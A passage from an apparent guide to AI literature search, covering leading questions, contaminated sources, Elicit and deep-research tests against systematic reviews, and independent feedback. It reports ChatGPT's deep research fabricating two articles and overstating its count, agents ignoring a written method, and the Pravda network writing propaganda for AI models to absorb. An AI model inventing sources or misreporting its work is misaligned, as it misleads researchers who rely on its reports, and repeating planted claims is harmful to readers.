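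The researchers compared only a few reviews on one topic and did the judging themselves, and their own selection of papers isn't a neutral standard either. But the comparison shows that the same model can reach quite different conclusions from two defensible reading lists, and a reader who sees only one of the reviews can't tell that another list would have changed the conclusion. None of these studies isolates the effect of a paper's age. Preferring recent work is reasonable when newer studies have better methods, but harmful when it removes older null results that are still valid.

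### Contaminated sources

Some pages look like ordinary evidence but shouldn't count as evidence, such as content farms, pages written for AI systems to pick up, and papers that journals have retracted for serious errors or misconduct. Opening a link can help, but only if the reader recognises the problem.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search, which let the chatbots answer more questions but also exposed them to unreliable pages.

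The headline overstates the decline. The chatbots refused 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. The share of all prompts answered without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the change was for the worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

Euronews (2025) reports rates ranging from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT at 40%. In January 2026 the average for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That round used only ten false claims, so a few unusually easy or hard ones could explain the improvement. NewsGuard ran another round in May 2026, but its public summary gives no rate.

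These tests also use harder questions than most people ask. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that some prompts are leading and others imitate someone trying to spread falsehoods. In the NPR experiment of July 2026, which NewsGuard helped design, half of the 30 questions were neutral and half were worded as if a false story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

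Some propagandists write for AI systems. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) says that Russia's Pravda network exists to get false claims into AI models. In May 2025, chatbots either repeated the network's claims or failed to respond 24% of the time. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. Many research questions also have few reliable sources, although few of them attract propaganda.

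A page can also be misleading because of who publishes it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard audit of 168 chatbot answers about US elections. In 48.2% of them, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard counted citations, so the answers may still have been accurate. It sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need them.

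Retracted papers are a more direct problem for researchers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of academic texts used to train language models, and found about a third of them. In a checked sample of those, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. A model answering from memory may have learned a paper's result without learning that it was retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, they answered that the paper had not been retracted.

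Models may also use a retracted paper when given one. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers without once mentioning the problem. *Dead Science Walking* proposes scoring AI research systems by the share of their supporting citations that either point to unretracted work or warn of the retraction. An answer with one unflagged retracted paper among 40 citations would score 97.5%, even if its conclusion depended on that paper.

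Retractions are at least easy to look up. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* reports that OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, included 397 of 400 retracted papers and correctly flagged 392 of them. Search tools could use those flags to warn readers automatically. Until they do, a researcher should open the journal's page for any study that matters, because a PDF hosted elsewhere may carry no retraction notice.

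### Looking for what the answer left out

The simplest check is to open a new chat and ask the opposite question, "Why do later school start times not improve grades?" If the original wording skewed the search towards positive studies, this one should return some of the six others. A neutral request, such as "List the studies that measured grades after a change in school start time, and what each found", may return both groups at once.

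Asking the opposite question is better for finding studies than for deciding between conclusions. A model that follows the premise will produce a second one-sided answer, with citations, even if nearly all the evidence supports the first. The researcher then has to compare the studies behind the two answers, because a case on each side doesn't mean the evidence is evenly split. The answers may also differ by chance. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, repeating a question changed the conclusion almost as often as reversing the question did. Asking each version two or three times helps separate the effect of wording from chance.

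The researcher can also ask the model for the strongest study that contradicts its answer, which gives them one specific paper to open and judge. A single good study that found no effect would rule out the claim that research consistently shows higher grades, and its reference list may lead to others. But the researcher still wouldn't know whether there are six more contrary studies or none, and the model may choose a weak one that is easy to dismiss.

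Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking the chatbot to take a "second whack" at the question by looking again at the evidence and sources. He says the second answer is usually better. This is his experience, not a measured result, but the check takes only a minute and could catch a weak source or a false premise that the model missed the first time. It is less likely to find studies that the tool's search can't reach, and asking the opposite question or requesting contrary evidence won't solve that problem either.

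Running several tools can turn up sources that one tool alone does not find, if they search different places. Grok reached BBC articles that Claude did not, and a tool built on a database of academic papers may find studies that a general web search misses. Disagreement between tools is useful because it points the researcher to a source or judgement worth examining.

Agreement between tools is much weaker evidence. Suppose each of three tools has a 30% chance of missing the six studies. If they miss them independently, all three will do so only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the misses come from gaps in a search index they share, the tools will all miss the studies together, 30% of the time. The second and third answers would then make the reader more confident without adding any information. Real tools fall somewhere in between, since they may have separate indexes but similar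 training data, and the same paywalls block them all. Pasting the same leading question into each tool also biases all the answers in the same way.

### Whether ordinary search is any better

A defender of AI search could reply that ordinary search has the same faults. Someone who types "benefits of later school start times" into Google will mostly see pages about benefits. Paywalls limit what people can read too, and few users look beyond the first page of results.

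There is good evidence for part of this reply. NPR compared chatbots with ordinary search results on the same 30 questions. A chatbot's answer failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of results failed if every relevant link repeated the story. The second rule is generous to search engines, because it assumes a reader would find and believe the one good link. The chatbots still failed less often than the links, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often, so the result depends on the product.

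A list of search results shows the reader more of the selection than a cited answer does. The list includes titles the reader didn't choose, one of which might be "No effect of delayed start on achievement", and it shows that there are more pages of results. For a cited answer, the model selects which of the pages ranked by the search engine to use. The reader can't see this second selection because the model presents it as a finished conclusion.

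In the study of 21 experts, participants hovered over about 12 results per question on Google and clicked about four. With the AI products, they hovered over about two sources and clicked about one. They had fewer to choose from, since the products displayed an average of 4.3 sources and cited only 3. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues see this as a loss of control over which evidence people consider. Fewer clicks could also mean that people found what they needed sooner. The study didn't measure whether they reached better conclusions.

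Some products list pages that the model found but didn't cite, which shows part of the otherwise hidden selection. In the DeepTRACE audit, the share of listed sources left uncited ranged from 0% for GPT-5's deep research agent to 66% for YouChat's. A researcher who suspects that an answer is one-sided can check those pages first for studies that the model may have left out.

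## Comparison with traditional literature search

Whether an AI tool searches the literature better than a person depends on how the person searches. A team writing a systematic review may spend months trying to find every relevant study, while most researchers type a few words into Google Scholar and read the first page or two of results. AI tools find far fewer studies than the review team does, but they may well do better than the quick search.

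### How a systematic search works

A systematic review follows a written protocol, with documented searches and stated rules for including studies. Klerings (2025), in *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, sets out the usual stages of the search. For a review of school start times and grades, the whole process might go like this:

1. The team writes a protocol before searching. It might include studies that compare grades before and after a school moved its start time, and exclude studies that measured only sleep. Fixing the rules first makes it harder to drop a study because of its result.
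2. A few exploratory searches turn up some relevant studies, and their wording suggests search terms.
3. A librarian or other specialist builds a Boolean query, which joins terms with AND and OR: `("start time*" OR "bell time*" OR "delayed start") AND (school* OR student*) AND (grade* OR GPA OR achievement)`. Each OR widens the search and each AND narrows it.
4. The specialist adapts the query to each database, since databases use different syntax and subject headings, and a second person checks it for mistakes.
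5. The team runs the searches and removes duplicates.
6. Two people separately read every title and abstract, then the full text of anything that might qualify, and settle their disagreements.
7. The team follows the references of the included studies and searches websites for reports that the databases lack.
8. The review publishes the queries, databases, dates and number of records at each stage, so that others can repeat the search.

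Most of the work in a traditional literature search goes into discarding irrelevant records. One review of the cost-effectiveness of physical activity programmes searched 15 databases and screened 4,868 records to find 50 studies. At one minute per record, that is 81 hours for each screener. Reviews use a second screener because people miss relevant studies. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which people who screened abstracts on their own missed 13% of relevant studies. If two screeners' misses were independent, both would miss a given relevant study less than 2% of the time.

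Even this method doesn't find everything. Klerings puts the median recall of human-written search strategies (the share of relevant studies they find) at 88%, with a range of 65% to 100%. Their precision (the share of results that are relevant) is about 2%, or one relevant study in every 50 records.

### Elicit against four published reviews

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) is the most detailed test of an AI search tool. Lau and Golder used Elicit Pro, the most expensive of three versions, between 24 February and 11 March 2025. They turned the questions from four recent health reviews into queries. For each query, Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked most relevant against inclusion criteria that the researchers had adjusted to match the original review.

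| Review | Eligible papers known | Found by the original search | Found by Elicit | Found only by Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 56 (97%) | 16 (28%) | 2 |
| Physical activity programmes | 51 | 50 (98%) | 13 (25%) | 1 |
| Drugs used in fertility treatment | 52 | 48 (92%) | 36 (69%) | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 41 (91%) | 16 (36%) | 4 |

On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible papers and the original searches found 94.5%. Elicit did best on the fertility review, which had the clearest inclusion rules.

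Elicit missed 125 papers that the original reviews included. Of these, 91 never made its list of 500, and it wrongly screened out the other 34. Gaps in database coverage explain few of the 91 omissions, because 76 of those papers were in Semantic Scholar, the database that Elicit searches. The limit of 500 doesn't fully explain them either. The vaping team found 56 reviews among only 381 records, so a good query could have fitted nearly all of them into a list of 500.

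The limit has since risen. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* (2026), a review that used Elicit for a first overview, describes a report from 31 July 2026 that ranked 5,000 records. The current version may therefore find more than the 2025 test suggests, but the extra records help only if screening keeps the relevant ones.

The 11 papers that only Elicit found are good evidence for using it as a second search. None of the four extra fertility trials was in MEDLINE or Embase, two of the main medical databases. The extra physical activity study was in one of the databases searched, but the team's filter for economic studies had removed it.

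These papers also suggest that 94.5% overstates the recall of the original searches. Lau and Golder could count only papers that one search or the other had found, so their total leaves out any that both missed. The 81 eligible papers that Elicit found provide another estimate of the original teams' recall. The teams already had 70 of them, or 86%, which is close to the median of 88% that Klerings reports.

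### Deep research and other tools

On 6 May 2025, Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4.1's deep research feature a search query and inclusion rules for studies of AI in dental implant treatment, and told it to search PubMed (*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, 2025). Two reviewers searched by hand with the same keywords, taking 13 and 15 hours, and found 23 relevant articles. ChatGPT found 11 of those articles in 19 minutes.

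ChatGPT had said it found 13 articles. When the researchers asked about the other two, it invented them. The researchers also judged one of the 11 real articles ineligible, because it mentioned AI only in its introduction.

The recall of 48% (11 of 23) may be too high. In its topic-by-topic discussion, the paper names 17 relevant articles that ChatGPT missed. With the 11 it found, that makes 28 articles, not 23, and a recall of 39%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

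*Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a presentation at the US National Academies, pooled 18 studies of 22 search tools. Median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any one product. The last search for studies was in October 2025, so the results do not cover 2026 tools.

Klerings covers many of the same kinds of tool and separates them by method, which explains much of the range.

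| Method | Search recall |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT lists relevant papers | 4–14% |
| A general language model writes a Boolean query | 4–44% |
| Elicit or Consensus searches its own database | 20–44% |
| A model specially trained to write Boolean queries writes one | 92–97% |
| People write the query | 88% (median) |

The specially trained models achieve high recall by returning far more records. The one that reached 97% recall had a precision of 0.03%, so a team would read more than 3,000 records for each relevant study, compared with about 50 for a human-written query. Both models were research pilots that other people couldn't readily use.

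A newer comparison, *Social determinants of health and periodontal disease in U.S. adults* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested how well AI tools summarize papers, not how well they find them. The researchers found seven papers themselves and uploaded them to the free versions of ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 in May 2026 and Perplexity in August. ChatGPT and Gemini covered nearly every item on a checklist of 11, such as study design and limitations. But they scored only 71% and 70% on how closely their summaries matched those written by experts, and 14% and 12% of the items they wrote had no support in the papers. Perplexity scored 24% for matching the experts. Each tool had one attempt, so chance could account for some of the gap. The results suggest that a complete reading list doesn't guarantee an accurate summary.

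### Precision and screening

Lau and Golder's test measured Elicit's precision after screening and that of the original searches before it, so Elicit's large apparent advantage does not come from a like-for-like comparison. Of the papers Elicit returned after screening, 41.8% were eligible, compared with 7.55% of the records from the original searches, which people had yet to screen.

A fairer comparison uses Elicit's lists of 500 papers before screening. Those lists contained 27, 24, 40 and 24 eligible papers, for an average precision of 5.8%. The original searches were slightly more precise on average, though Elicit was more precise for two of the four reviews. Elicit's advantage therefore came from its automatic screening.

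That advantage is still valuable to someone who wants a short reading list. Across the four reviews, Elicit returned 191 papers, of which 81 were eligible. The original teams screened 11,904 records to find 195 eligible papers. A person using Elicit would therefore read two or three papers for each eligible one, while the teams screened about 61 records for each.

Elicit advertises a much higher recall, but for screening papers it has already been given. In a company test in spring 2025, a language model extracted relevant papers from 58 published reviews. The company added irrelevant papers from a search on Consensus, leaving out any that looked too relevant. Elicit kept 93.6% of the relevant papers and rejected 62.8% of the irrelevant ones. The company estimates that recall would be about 96% if users corrected badly written criteria.

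This score doesn't account for studies that the search missed. The screening figure also looks high compared with the result of the independent test. In that test, Elicit kept 81 (70%) of the 115 eligible papers in the lists of 500, even though the researchers had adjusted the criteria.

Other systems have screened better. In *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), a group of open models voted on whether each of nearly 43,000 records belonged in a review. The researchers chose a combination of models that missed no relevant records on the test set, so its perfect result on that set partly reflects how they chose it. It cut human screening by about 90%. When they later checked 500 of the 36,816 records it had rejected, two were relevant. At that rate it would have missed about 147 papers while finding 1,819, for a recall of about 93%. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but this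 is close to the 87% recall implied by the 13% miss rate for a single human screener, and it required about a tenth of the reading.

### Large gains over keyword search

For someone who would otherwise spend ten minutes on Google Scholar, the right comparison is that quick search, not a systematic one. The evaluations that Klerings reviewed don't measure quick searches, but a person who reads 20 results for the vaping question can find at most 20 of the 58 eligible reviews, or 34%. Elicit found 28%. Keyword results always include some irrelevant papers, so Elicit could easily match or beat the quick search.

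In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) report much larger gains. They took 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and tested whether software could find the works each one cited. The simplest method sent keyword queries, written by a language model, to three academic databases. The full system also followed the reference lists of the papers it found, up to three steps, and ranked all the results by similarity to the original paper. They also tested two existing AI search systems, PaSa and ScholarQA.

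| Method | Recall in top 20 | Recall in top 100 | Recall in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword queries, no re-ranking | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| PaSa | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| ScholarQA | 7.7% | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| Full system | 9.6% | 22.2% | 51.9% |

With about 10,000 results, the full system passed 80% recall. The keyword queries never got much above 15%, even with 100,000 results.

The simple method doesn't represent a person searching with keywords, because a person who saw almost nothing relevant in the first 100 results would change the query, and the simple method didn't. The full system also read the finished paper with its citations removed, whereas PaSa and ScholarQA received only the abstract. A researcher starting a project has no finished paper to give it. Reaching 80% recall also requires a lot of reading. The papers cited about 37 works each, so finding 30 of them among 10,000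 results means a precision of 0.3%, well below that of a human-written Boolean query.

The test does show how much a search can gain by following references. Systematic reviewers have long done this by hand, and software makes it easy to do for thousands of papers.

Sahu and colleagues also dispute the use of human reference lists as the standard. A language model judged 51% of the works cited by human authors to be at least moderately relevant to their paper, compared with 86–88% of the papers chosen by the two best versions of the system. Human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or their co-authors.

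The criticism of reference lists is partly right. A search tool shouldn't lose points for failing to guess which software a computer science paper used and cited, or for finding a relevant paper that the authors overlooked. But the relevance ratings favour the system, because the judge compared each candidate's title and abstract with the paper, and the system had chosen its candidates using the same information. The judge gave low scores to standard methods and datasets that the authors had good reason to cite.

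The objection is weaker against the tests by Lau and Golder and by Bencze and colleagues, which used lists of studies that met written criteria. Lau and Golder also checked whether the extra papers Elicit found should have been included.

### Whether someone else can repeat the search

Other researchers can rerun a published Boolean query with the original date limits and check whether it returns the same records. They can also criticise the query without running it, for example by pointing out that it lacks the term "bell schedule".

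AI searches are harder to repeat than traditional ones. Klerings cites a study in which the same prompt gave different results in Elicit. In *Testing AI Academic Search Engines*, Tay ran identical questions five times in two assistants that write Boolean queries. Web of Science's assistant wrote a different query about one time in five, and Scopus AI varied more. Both display the query, so a researcher can save it and run it again without the AI. Elicit shows its screening criteria and the reasons for each decision, but Lau and Golder note that it doesn't show the query it used to find the papers.

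The screening can be inconsistent too. In the physical activity review, Elicit treated two copies of the same article as separate studies and gave them different scores, so it accepted one and rejected the other. It also accepted nine papers published before 2015, although its instructions excluded them.

Repeatability helps others detect bias. Suppose a search for studies of school start times misses most of those that found no effect. With a published query, a critic may be able to see which words caused the problem. If an AI tool gives only a list of papers, the critic has to do a separate search to learn that anything is missing.

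Booth points out in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification* that the scholarly AI tools Elicit, Undermind and Consensus all rely heavily on the same index, Semantic Scholar. Combining one of them with a conventional database is therefore likely to give more independent results than using all three together.

### Time

The dental study reports the clearest difference in time, with the AI search taking 19 minutes and the manual search taking 28 hours of combined work. But the AI search found fewer than half of the 23 relevant articles. A team that needed all of them would still have had to do the manual search, so the AI search would have saved it little time. Someone who needed ten good articles to decide whether the topic was worth pursuing would have saved more than 27 hours of work.

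There is little other evidence on time. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) found 222 evaluations of AI tools for reviews, only nine of which reported time or workload. It also cites an estimate that a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average. For a school board that votes in two months, the realistic alternative to an AI search is therefore a quick search by a staff member, unless someone has already published a review.

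### What people learn by searching

Chirag Shah, who studies information retrieval, and the linguist Emily Bender object to chatbots as search tools even when the answers are correct. Bender (2024) writes in *Information literacy and chatbots as search* that a finished answer cuts off the work people do to make sense of a subject, including refining the question, seeing how different sources bear on it and learning where each source comes from.

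Bender gives the example of a medical search that returns links to a university hospital, WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. Someone who sees the four links can judge how well each source suits the question and gradually learn which ones to trust. The forum may also put them in touch with people who have the same illness. A chatbot that blends the four into one paragraph removes those opportunities. Adding links doesn't solve the problem, according to Bender, because the summary discourages people from opening them. Bender argues that a system that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to spot its errors.

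Bender uses reasoning and examples to support the claim about learning, but doesn't measure what users learn. But the Pew study described earlier is good evidence for one step of the argument. People in that study clicked ordinary search results about half as often when an AI summary appeared above them.

The main reply is that many people would never have done the work the chatbot replaces. Someone with ten minutes won't compare a dozen studies of school timetables, and few people outside universities know how to build a Boolean query. AI search can also help people who don't read English comfortably. Tay notes that many of these tools can find relevant English papers from questions in other languages, and that some answer in the language of the question. Bender accepts that commercial search engines are bad too, but argues that this doesn't make chatbots an improvement.

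A published systematic review is also a finished answer, and doctors aren't expected to repeat the search behind each one they read. Relying on a review is reasonable because specialists did the sense-making and left a record that others can check. A chatbot's answer lacks most of that record. The objection is therefore strongest when people accept the model's conclusion on a subject they need to understand, and much weaker when they use the answer as a list of sources and read those themselves. Some tools also help refine the question. Booth recommends Undermind for this, as an automated version of the interview a librarian uses to work out what someone is looking for.

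### What evidence-synthesis bodies allow

In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, all of which set standards for systematic reviews, published a joint position on AI. Flemyng and colleagues explain that review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity. People must oversee the AI and remain responsible for the result. Review authors must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including the tool's version, the date, the purpose and the evidence that it works for that purpose.

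More specific guidance followed in March 2026 from a project called Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis, and Cochrane reproduces part of it. Under this guidance, reviewers can use AI agents that develop and run their own searches, such as Undermind and Elicit, to get a sense of the literature at an early stage, but should not use them for formal evidence retrieval.

Cochrane is testing AI for two other stages, screening and data extraction, which it considers the most promising uses. It chose two products, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and says the choice isn't an endorsement. Under rules it published in June 2026, Cochrane will stop testing a tool for screening if the tool finds fewer than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the results rule out a true rate of 95% or more. Elicit's 70% in the 2025 test would have been below the 80% minimum. Cochrane expected the trial's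 results in the latter part of 2026.

### Which method suits which task

| Task | Main method | Use of AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a known paper | Search for its title or author | Helpful if the researcher remembers only what it found |
| Scoping a topic | AI search | Start here |
| Writing a narrative review | AI search and database search together | Finds papers that keywords miss |
| Writing a systematic review | The full traditional method | An extra search |
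| Showing that no study exists | The full traditional method | Looks for a counterexample |

A title search is the quickest way to find a known paper, and it leads to the article itself. AI search is useful for finding a half-remembered paper from a description, such as "the study where only first-period grades improved".

Scoping means getting an overview of a topic, often to decide whether a project is worth starting. Missing half the studies does limited harm at this stage, and a short list in which four out of ten papers are relevant saves a lot of reading. Lau and Golder suggest using Elicit to estimate the cost of a review for a grant proposal, or to find a first set of papers whose wording can improve a Boolean query.

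A narrative review does not claim to include all the literature, so completeness matters less, but a one-sided selection of studies can still reverse the conclusion. The researcher should combine an AI search with at least one conventional database, check the references in the best papers, and search specifically for studies that disagree.

The 11 papers that only Elicit found are a good reason to run an AI search after the main one in a systematic review. AI may also help keep a finished review up to date. Booth's slides report that, in a colleague's experience, Undermind's automatic updates had found every new relevant paper for several guideline projects. That is encouraging, but it's one user's impression, not a controlled test.

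Showing that no study exists is the hardest task for any search. Suppose one study of later start times in rural schools exists, and a method's recall is its chance of finding that study. A search with 40% recall will miss it 60% of the time, and one with 88% recall will miss it 12% of the time. If the misses are independent, running both searches lowers the chance of missing it to about 7%. The real chance is probably higher, because a study obscure enough for one search to miss is likely to be missed by the other. An AI search is still worth running first, because it could disprove the claim within minutes by finding a single real study. If it finds nothing, the researcher still needs to do the full search.

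## Independent feedback, and questions that lack it

Even if a search found every study of school start times, the researcher would still have to work out what the studies show together. Checking that conclusion takes independent feedback, which is evidence about whether it is right from something other than the same model, the same sources or the researcher's prior opinion. Rereading the studies or asking the model whether it is sure doesn't provide that evidence.

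*Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) suggests three questions for deciding whether a check is independent. What does it add that the process behind the result didn't have? What unwelcome answer could it give? Which exact claim would that answer reject? Suppose a model predicts that a later start will add 2% to a district's bus costs. The first year's bus bill would be an independent check because the model couldn't have seen it, it could show a rise of 6%, and that rise would reject the claim about costs, though not a claim about grades.

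### Forms of independent feedback

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Software confirms that every step of a proof follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |
| Experiment | Researchers choose schools by lot to start an hour later, then compare grades | Whether other schools would get the same result |
| Outcome that arrives | A statistics agency publishes the unemployment rate that a model forecast | Whether the forecast was skilful or lucky |
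| Decision that succeeds or fails | A district moves its start time, and grades rise or don't | Whether something else changed the grades |
| Review by someone with separate knowledge | The manager of the bus fleet reads the cost estimate | Anything the reviewer doesn't know either |

These forms of feedback differ a lot in strength. A proof checker rejects an invalid step every time. A school district that changes its timetable may also hire new teachers that year, so its students' grades are weaker evidence about the timetable's effect than a trial with a comparison group.

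Review is the form of feedback that people most easily overrate. A colleague who reads only the model's report can spot a contradiction in it but cannot tell that a study is missing. The fleet manager is useful because of what she knows about buses, which doesn't depend on the model. Meiklejohn points out that human reviewers also rush, disagree and reward familiar methods.

### Why a second answer adds little

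A check is strong if a favourable result is much more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a conclusion is 60% likely to be true and asks the model again. If the model would repeat itself 95% of the time when right and 90% of the time when wrong, a second "yes" raises the probability to:

(0.60 × 0.95) ÷ (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.61

If an experiment supports the conclusion 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a supporting result would raise the same 60% probability to 86%. Asking the model again has some value, because a changed answer shows that the answer is unstable and, in this example, would lower the probability to 43%. But the model usually repeats its answer, which here raises the probability by only about one percentage point.

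For the same reason, asking a second model adds little if it shares sources and training data with the first, as the tools discussed earlier do. Finding a web page that repeats the claim from the same study doesn't help either. A page that reports new data from another district counts as independent feedback, because those data could have contradicted the claim.

Meiklejohn learned this from a project that went wrong. He had AI agents analyse years of recordings by the band Goose, and they built a detector for passages where the band leaves a song's written structure and improvises. He described the detector on a web page and showed it to two friends. Then he tested the detector on 44 recordings that the agents hadn't used to develop it, and it failed because it wrongly classified changes within composed songs as improvisation. He started again with a written method that warned against cutting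 the music into fixed 90-second blocks. The agents' code used them anyway, and nothing in the automated process reported the conflict.

The same agents did better on a question whose answers could be checked. Meiklejohn also wanted software to identify songs as the band played them on a live stream. At a concert in August 2026, the software proposed the right title at least once for 10 of 12 songs. Twelve songs are too few for a precise accuracy rate, but each title was either right or wrong, and the agents had built the software before the concert took place.

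### Four situations that can look the same

A conclusion may be unconfirmed for any of four reasons. The reader may be able to check it in minutes, but nobody has done so yet. Only a specialist may be able to check it. It may be impossible for anyone to check before the reader has to act. Or people may disagree about whether there is any fact to check.

A conclusion is unverifiable if the reader can't get independent feedback on it in time for it to matter. A conclusion that only a specialist can check is therefore unverifiable for a reader who can't find or pay one. Whether a conclusion can be verified depends as much on the reader's deadline as on the subject. A model's answer looks equally finished whether or not the reader can check it, so the reader has to work out which is the case.

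| Question | What could check the answer | Who can check it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| On what date did Germany sign the Treaty of Versailles? | The treaty itself | This reader, in minutes |
| How much does a certain drug lower blood pressure? | Randomised trials | This reader can read past trials, but only specialists can run a new one |
| Is this theorem true? | A machine-checked proof, or experts in the field | Anyone with the software if a formal proof exists, otherwise a few specialists |
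| Will unemployment be higher in six months? | The published figure | Nobody now, everybody in six months |
| How many deaths does a charity prevent per million dollars? | Trials, surveys and delivery records, for parts of the estimate | Specialists can check parts, and nobody can observe the total |
| Is this AI safety proposal worth funding? | Running the project, in part | Perhaps nobody before the risk it addresses arrives |
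| Should a charity value saving a child above saving an adult? | Nothing that all sides accept | People dispute whether there is a fact |

The questions aren't ordered by difficulty. A theorem may be far harder to prove than a drug's effect is to estimate, but once someone has written the proof in a form that software can check, a reader can confirm that it is valid without understanding it. The reader still needs to know that the formal statement matches the theorem.

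A model answering the drug question might report that a trial found a drop of 10 points, with a plausible range of 6 to 14, and the reader can open the trial to confirm those numbers. But the reader may want to know how much the drug will help patients older than those in the trial. Rereading the trial won't answer that, and a new trial could take years.

The charity question also breaks into parts. Trials can show how much a malaria drug reduces illness, and surveys can show how many children took it. But nobody can observe deaths that didn't happen, so the number of deaths prevented always comes from a calculation. If the charity evaluator has to compare saving a life with raising a family's income, that calculation includes a moral judgement.

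Some philosophers hold that moral questions have true answers regardless of what anyone thinks, and others deny it. Even if the first group is right, no experiment or future event will produce an answer that people who disagree must accept. A reader can still check the factual claims in a moral argument and whether its principles contradict each other.

### Why skill needs feedback

Feedback corrects individual conclusions and teaches people how far to trust a method or an adviser. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing, late or misleading. A tennis player sees within a second where the ball lands, while a manager who rejects a job applicant rarely finds out how good the applicant would have been.

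One of Hogarth's examples comes from the physician Lewis Thomas. A doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital was famous for recognising typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and went from bed to bed without washing his hands. Many of the patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because he had infected them. He got plenty of prompt feedback, and it seemed to confirm a skill he didn't have. An outcome counts as independent feedback only if making the prediction didn't help to cause it.

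Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors in expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those cues from prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and intensive care nurses largely meet both conditions, but people who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't, however experienced they are.

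They also concluded that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Confidence comes largely from having a coherent story, and people in a wicked environment can tell themselves coherent stories for a whole career. A person can also be skilled at some parts of a job and only feel skilled at others.

The same conditions apply to someone learning how far to trust a chatbot. A researcher who asks for 100 treaty dates and looks up each one will know roughly how often the chatbot gets dates wrong. If the researcher asks for 100 verdicts on research proposals instead, they will learn only how the verdicts sound and how often they match the researcher's own opinion. In the car-comparison experiment described earlier, participants never learned whether their choices were right, and those with the error-prone AI tool rated it as highly for reliability as others rated ordinary search.

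Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and their conditions don't rule out careful reasoning on questions without feedback. Someone who works through an argument step by step gives others a chance to find a bad step. But the last step is to weigh the considerations against each other, and the reader usually still has to trust someone's judgement for that.

### GiveWell's trial

A charity evaluator's conclusions are harder to check than a treaty date but easier to check than the answer to a moral question. GiveWell studies global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to those it considers most cost-effective. To "red team" research is to look deliberately for ways it could be wrong. GiveWell's staff didn't have time to do this thoroughly for every programme. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how they tried having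 language models do it from May to September 2025.

For each of six programme areas, staff had ChatGPT's deep research feature write a 15- to 20-page overview of the academic literature. They then gave a model that overview, GiveWell's report and some internal documents. They prompted the model to list 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. Researchers then decided which were worth pursuing. Staff spent about 15 minutes per area running the prompts and about an hour reviewing the results.

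| Programme area | Critiques | Worth pursuing | Of these, new to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating drinking water | About 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | About 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening in pregnancy | About 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | About 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Preventive malaria drugs for children | Three separate runs | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | About 15 | 3 | 1 |

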